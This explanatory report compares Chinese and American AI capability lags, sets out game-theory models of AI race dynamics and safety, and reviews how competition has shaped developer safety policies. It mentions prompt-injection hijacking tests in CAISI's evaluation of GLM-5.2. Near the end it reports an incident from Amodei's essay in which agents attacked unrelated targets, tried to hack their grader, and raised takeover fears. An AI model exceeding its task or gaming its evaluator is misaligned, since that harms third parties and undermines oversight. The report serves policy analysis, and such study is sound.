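| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High school competition mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |

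DeepSeek's own report suggests a much smaller gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only two months behind.

Both organizations have an interest in the result. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure it was running the model properly. But outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

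In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 came out in June and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI had tried to be fair to GLM-5.2. For example, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt on the mathematics tests, which raised the model's scores there by 5 to 10%.

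CAISI also tested how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads, and none succeeded. In any case, someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

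CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but only in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, while the top American models averaged 76%. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

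In a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

K3.1 Pro has since done much better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The lag was about five months, measured to the date Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither model completed the hardest network.

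### Other recent estimates

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. This was a week before K3.1 Pro came out, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

A model that is six months behind can still do serious damage. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

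Some published figures are less precise. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, puts China 3 to 12 months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That is a forecast, so it isn't directly comparable to Raschka's figure of three months.

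The measured lags are these:

| Source | Date | Chinese or open-weight models | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Capabilities index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Tests in four fields | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
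| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 months |
| UK AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions and answers end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind across nine public tests and eight to ten months behind across eight private ones.

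Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are public. On the tests where it trailed badly, even the best models fell far short of a perfect score. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the mathematics tests, so a better model could not score much higher.

Older comparisons have the same problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on the tests that were standard when they came out. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had already released o1-preview, a reasoning model whose advantage was on harder problems.

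The gap also depends on when it is measured. When K3.1 Pro came out, it was 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released stronger models in between. Artificial Analysis had also revised the index in late October, so the two gaps aren't on quite the same scale.

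Most estimates also leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations, and it scored 57% on ExploitBench. Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, scored 38%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than the lag between released models.

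Finally, several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they compare China with the United States only indirectly. The two comparisons often give similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But the results already differed slightly in March 2026, when China's top model on Arena was a closed model from ByteDance that scored 10 points above the best open-weight model.

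In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will stop being free to download, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. If other companies do the same, open-weight models could fall further behind even while China's best models catch up.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, yet they stay within a few months of the frontier. Many American officials and companies attribute this to distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than having a model discover good solutions by trial and error. Developers everywhere also distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V4 to imitate several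 specialist models.

The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors.

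The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement in K3 mainly to its own design work. Its innovations include a new training algorithm and a more efficient way to process long texts. These may well explain much of the improvement, but they don't rule out distillation, because a developer could use all of them and still train on another model's answers.

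After K3 came out in July, Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation, and for about two months Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models. Some observers took this as confirmation that Chinese companies had depended on copying. 佘 replies that Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement, with the defenses still in place.

Neither argument is strong. Two months is a short time to go without a flagship model. On the other side, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, so the new model would have kept anything K3 had learned from American models before the defenses improved.

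The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly in cybersecurity. This could be because American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. K3.1 Pro did much better a few months later, which suggests that Moonshot found another way to train those skills, although UK AISI tested the two models on different simulated networks.

The next generation of Chinese models may not settle the question either. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to 2027, and Moonshot estimates that the time between its major releases could double, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). Radar Digital attributes the delays to both the chip restrictions and the measures against distillation, so if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which was responsible. Better evidence would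 have to come from the developers' training data, which they don't publish. Distillation has probably helped some Chinese developers, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Where Chinese models lead

China is ahead in open-weight models. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro scores 337 points and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323, a gap of about three months. The previous leaders in 2026 were also Chinese, including GLM-5 on Arena in March and GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests in June.

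Chinese models are also popular with software developers. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. China Daily reports that its most-used model in the 30 days to early October was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which processed about 85 trillion tokens, and that GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion. These figures overstate China's share of worldwide use, because many customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy from those companies directly. OpenRouter is also small compared with China's home market. V4.1 Flash averaged under 3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, while Premier Li Qiang put the total for all Chinese language models in May at over 100 trillion a day.

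The DeepSeek and Z.ai models are both "Flash" versions, designed for speed and low cost. That fits the prediction in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that open models will gain most in repetitive automated work, such as routine business processes. A company sorting a million invoices doesn't need the best model available. The article also argues that closed developers can pull ahead in some areas, possibly by training on feedback from their users. Developers of open-weight models get less of this feedback because many people run the models on their own machines.

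Open weights also let customers keep sensitive data on their own computers and adapt the model to a particular job, as Cursor and Harvey did with Moonshot's models. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks.

The price difference is smaller than it first appears. The CNAS report says that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter. But a low price per token saves little if a model needs many more tokens to finish a job. CAISI therefore compared the cost per solved task of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Moonshot's newest flagship, K3.1 Pro, costs half as much per token as Claude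 Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

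## Why might a race make developers less careful?

Precautions take time, so a developer that fears losing a race has a reason to skip some of them. Researchers have built mathematical models of this problem since at least 2013. Most predict more danger when rivals are nearly level and losing would hurt badly. Their results differ on whether rivals are safer when they know how far apart they are, which matters when both sides rely on poor counts of AI models.

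### A model of teams racing to build AI

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
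3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster that affects every team.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

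Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can then do one of two things:

- **Stay behind.** The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect (1 − e) × s.
- **Overtake.** The follower has to make up the gap by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins, but its AI works with a probability of only about s − Δ, which is also what it can expect to gain.

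Overtaking isn't worth it as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e) × s. Rearranging gives:

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, it therefore sets its safety level at Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader who is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but it can already expect a payoff of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by staying behind, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%. If the teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. That extreme result depends on the assumption that even the smallest edge decides the race.

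Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 0.8 have a 59% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 35%, while keeping it at 0.8 but having five teams raises the chance to 79%. These percentages are useful for comparing races, but they don't estimate the danger of real AI development.

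### What a mistake about the gap would do

In the model, teams respond to the gap they believe in, so a shared mistake can change the outcome. To work out an example, we also need the follower's safety level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that it is 1 − e times the leader's. With an enmity of 0.8, there are four cases:

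| True lead | Lead both teams believe | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.025 | Leader | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.025 | Leader | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Follower | 90% |

In the second row, both teams think the race is closer than it is. The leader gives up three-quarters of its safety, though it would have won without doing so. A count of models could have this effect if it makes a distant rival look close.

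Exaggerating the lead doesn't help either. In the last row, the leader takes more precautions than its true lead allows, and the follower, with a safety level of only 0.1, overtakes it.

The example shows only the direction of the effect. Nobody knows how to convert a lag of three or eight months between American and Chinese models into a lead on this scale, and real rivals may not make the same mistake.

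Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a real case of a misjudged gap. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The case shows that a mistaken belief in a gap can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the main effect was that the United States built more missiles, rather than that it skipped precautions.

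### When more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8:

| What each team knows | Capabilities between 0 and 1 | Capabilities between 0 and 2 |
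|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

In the right-hand column, teams differ more in capability, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would make any difference, so it is fairly cautious. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this situation in 2013, because they knew what staff and equipment they had but not how hard the problem was.

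When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which becomes unlikely when capabilities vary a lot. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, which can happen even between two very capable teams.

*Racing to the Precipice* says in its summary that danger increases the more teams know about capabilities, but in the left-hand column it is slightly safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Both columns show the least danger when no team knows any capability, even its own.

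Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck. In their version, a team with a small advantage probably wins but may not. They call the strength of this effect "decisiveness", m, and calculate a team's chance of winning from its performance lead, d (the difference between the two scores):

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × d))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. If m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. If m is 50, the same lead gives a 99% chance, almost as in the original model.

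They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are decisive. In their main example, this happens above an m of about 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that, public information is safer because a country that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble, whereas a country that knows only that it is weak may gamble in the hope that its rival is weak too.

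The effect of a race on safety may depend on its stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that early nuclear research was not decisive because nobody knew how much uranium a bomb needed. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. As the requirements became clearer, American scientists began to hide their results and moved ahead without finishing some safety calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

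It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The researchers expect people who think progress will be fast and certain to believe that small leads matter more. If so, exaggerated claims about how soon a breakthrough will come could make developers less careful, even if everyone judges the gap between competitors correctly.

### How people behave in race games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a simple online race in which paid participants each ran a company and competed against one other player. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival chose.

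From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

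The last two columns of the table show what each player could expect to earn in a nine-round game if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk of a setback | How often players chose Unsafe | Expected earnings, both always Safe | Expected earnings, both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would earn over eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe was tempting because, against a rival who always chose Safe, choosing it once in nine rounds would win the race with only a 10% risk of a setback. That would raise a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

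Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence their choices. Neither prediction held up. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 players in their main analysis, and the clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

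The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Players who were ahead were more likely to choose Safe, but mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

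The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some players may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more each round. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, unlike the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In a separate test, a small Qwen model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. An AI model's moves may therefore reflect confusion about the game, and they are weak evidence of how companies behave. Among the human players, winners had chosen Unsafe 16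 percentage points more often than losers, as expected in a game where Unsafe is faster.

Role-playing games allow more realistic decisions but are harder to measure. *Intelligence Rising*, first developed in 2018, lets participants explore how AI might develop over the coming years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) bases its lessons on the judgment of the game's three senior facilitators rather than on a count of what players did.

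### More competitors and faster development

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its money, staff and computing power between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

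Once there are enough companies in the race, they keep racing even though each would expect AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A company that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. If there are few, AGI can be safer because each company can do more safety work, but if there are many, it becomes more dangerous. Limiting a developer's computing power could therefore make that developer either more or less careful.

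*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers a period that begins when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Three competing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each had the same limit on the computing power it could use to make its models more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

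Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore can't predict how fast companies will go or how dangerous that will be, and is more useful for comparing remedies. If all three companies raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power but kept racing, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. In this model, slowing down reduces risk more than giving safety research more computing power, because it gives researchers time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive.

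Gan also separates two reasons companies race too fast: they want to win, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. The desire to win explains about 65% of the extra risk when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. So companies with no interest in beating each other would still go faster than is good for them as a group.

### Can rivals hold back out of self-interest?

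*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be worse. In this model, two countries each decide whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version shows why the limit matters. Suppose the countries are equally advanced, the winner gets everything, and a country that races while the other pauses is certain to win. A safe win is worth 1, and each country loses C in a catastrophe.

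| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, a country is still tempted to race unless C, the harm from a catastrophe, is more than about 2.3. If the rival races, racing is always better, because pausing gives up the prize without removing the danger. So if C is above that level, each country would rather pause, provided it could trust the other to do the same. Both countries race if C is lower.

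In the full model, the winner is uncertain, so a country that pauses still has some chance of coming first. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing becomes the best choice even if the rival races. Roussel and colleagues still find that racing is most tempting when the countries are nearly level. They argue that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and they cite open letters and opinion polls. These are only indirect evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe.

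*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a less hopeful model, in which two equally matched rivals deploy advanced AI too early even though a catastrophe would hurt both. The model assumes that both rivals learn about safety at the same fixed rate, however much they spend on it.

A real developer can also watch what its rival does and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the companies are in danger only when the more capable one has AI too advanced for that knowledge to make safe.

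For example, suppose both companies' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they go no faster than safety work allows. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both do better by holding back if it also brings a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. They may still race, though. Over a middle range of risk, racing and holding back are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high risk, steady racing is no longer stable.

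Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide new models for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so it gains more by cheating. Being able to see that a rival has slowed down can therefore help prevent a race. The finding that information can be dangerous comes from a different theoretical model, in which learning that a rival is close can start a race. A count of released models does little to show whether a rival has slowed down, because it leaves out what developers are building in private.

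### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a race with one winner, but in today's AI market the lead can pass from one company to another overnight while both stay in business. If coming second is only a small loss, enmity is low. In the paper's model, when the lead is 0.1, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the safety level from 0.125 to 0.5.

If several developers succeed, more than one can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. With an enmity of 0.8 and neither side knowing anyone's capability, both choose safety levels 40% lower than when only the winner's precautions count. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

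Another objection is that safety helps products sell. A business that lets an AI system read its email wants one that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a message. Suppose customers value safety enough that each unit of it sets a team back only half a unit in the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level then doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. If safety didn't set teams back at all, even evenly matched rivals would choose to be completely safe.

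This objection is strongest for faults that customers notice. A buyer gains little from safeguards that stop someone else from using the same model to plan an attack. Buyers also can't easily tell whether a developer has tested for rare but catastrophic failures. A race could therefore weaken the precautions that matter most for preventing a disaster without making models less reliable in everyday use.

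If one developer publishes a better way to detect dangerous behavior, its competitors can use it without repeating the work, and whoever wins the race will be safer. But a developer that expects to get its rivals' research for free has less reason to fund its own. Safer technology may also encourage people to take more risks with it, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

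Sharing research on capabilities could help too. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. Releasing a model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, achieves only part of this, because the developer can still keep its methods and its next model secret.

The assumption that everyone shares the disaster fits a loss of control over AI better than it fits most other harms. If criminals use an AI model for fraud, the victims suffer most of the harm, so the developer has less reason to be careful than this assumption implies, whether or not it has a rival. The developer has more reason to prevent a security failure that would drive away its own customers, because it would bear that loss itself.

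Finally, the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* can use its lead only for safety, because winning by more earns it nothing extra. Real companies can earn more by getting further ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may race some way past the safe level before it pauses. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues found that a wider gap between rivals reduces risk when they are not very hostile but increases it when they are very hostile.

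The American atomic bomb project is a historical example. Its scientists feared Germany would build a bomb first, and some worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose the war.

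## Has competition changed what AI companies do about safety?

Competition has changed what the leading American companies promise. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have safety policies that can require less of them if rivals are careless or catch up. Companies' actions are harder to attribute to competition. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training a model and several Chinese developers tightened their rules, although their rivals were as close as before.

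### Clauses about rivals in safety policies

Each of the three companies has a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for any model that has those capabilities. The policies differ on how a rival's behavior affects those requirements.

| Company | Policy | Effect of a rival's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
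| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Google's adoption of some precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, 2026 | Anthropic's duty to delay a dangerous model ends when it has used up its lead |

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. The company must confirm that the rival's model is dangerous, judge that changing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards, but they would still have to block more than 50%.

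Google's wording is looser. Its reasoning is that some precautions do society little good unless every major developer takes them.

What Anthropic's policy requires depends on how far ahead the company is. If it has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone. If Anthropic were two months ahead, the policy could make it wait about two months. The amount of caution required would therefore depend on estimates of the gap between competitors, and published estimates of China's lag alone range from about three to eight months.

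Anthropic is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety commitment and giving competition as a reason. When it loosened its commitment to stop if its safeguards weren't ready, in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing the same requests. An open-weight model is the most likely trigger, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

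The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a second badly trained system can cause a disaster of its own however many others already exist. Clauses like these can also let one careless developer lower everyone's standards, although OpenAI's clause limits this by requiring OpenAI to stay safer than the rival.

### Why Amodei called for slower progress

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He warned that if this process, called recursive self-improvement, went unchecked, developers might become unable to understand or control the results.

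The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic and other companies had seen similar, less serious incidents.

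Amodei wrote that commercial pressure could make the risks worse, but neither reason was about a rival catching up. He had not supported calls for a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, so he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

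He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check how it trains models and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
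3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

Amodei did not want the United States to lose its lead over China because of the slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

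Anthropic had already taken this position in July, before the essay, when it urged tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

Public pressure may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay. It appeared four days after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, published widely read warnings about the speed of AI development (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Amodei could have written the essay in response in that time, but he might have been preparing it already.

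### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was taking other steps voluntarily.

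One of these was a 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as an experiment that applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, the company will not use the new model for research intended to make future models more capable. The wait applies to this research, not to the model's release to customers. Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using older models in the meantime, so the rule slows recursive self-improvement without stopping it.

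The other step was to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The company moved pretraining, the first stage, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

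Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest American rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

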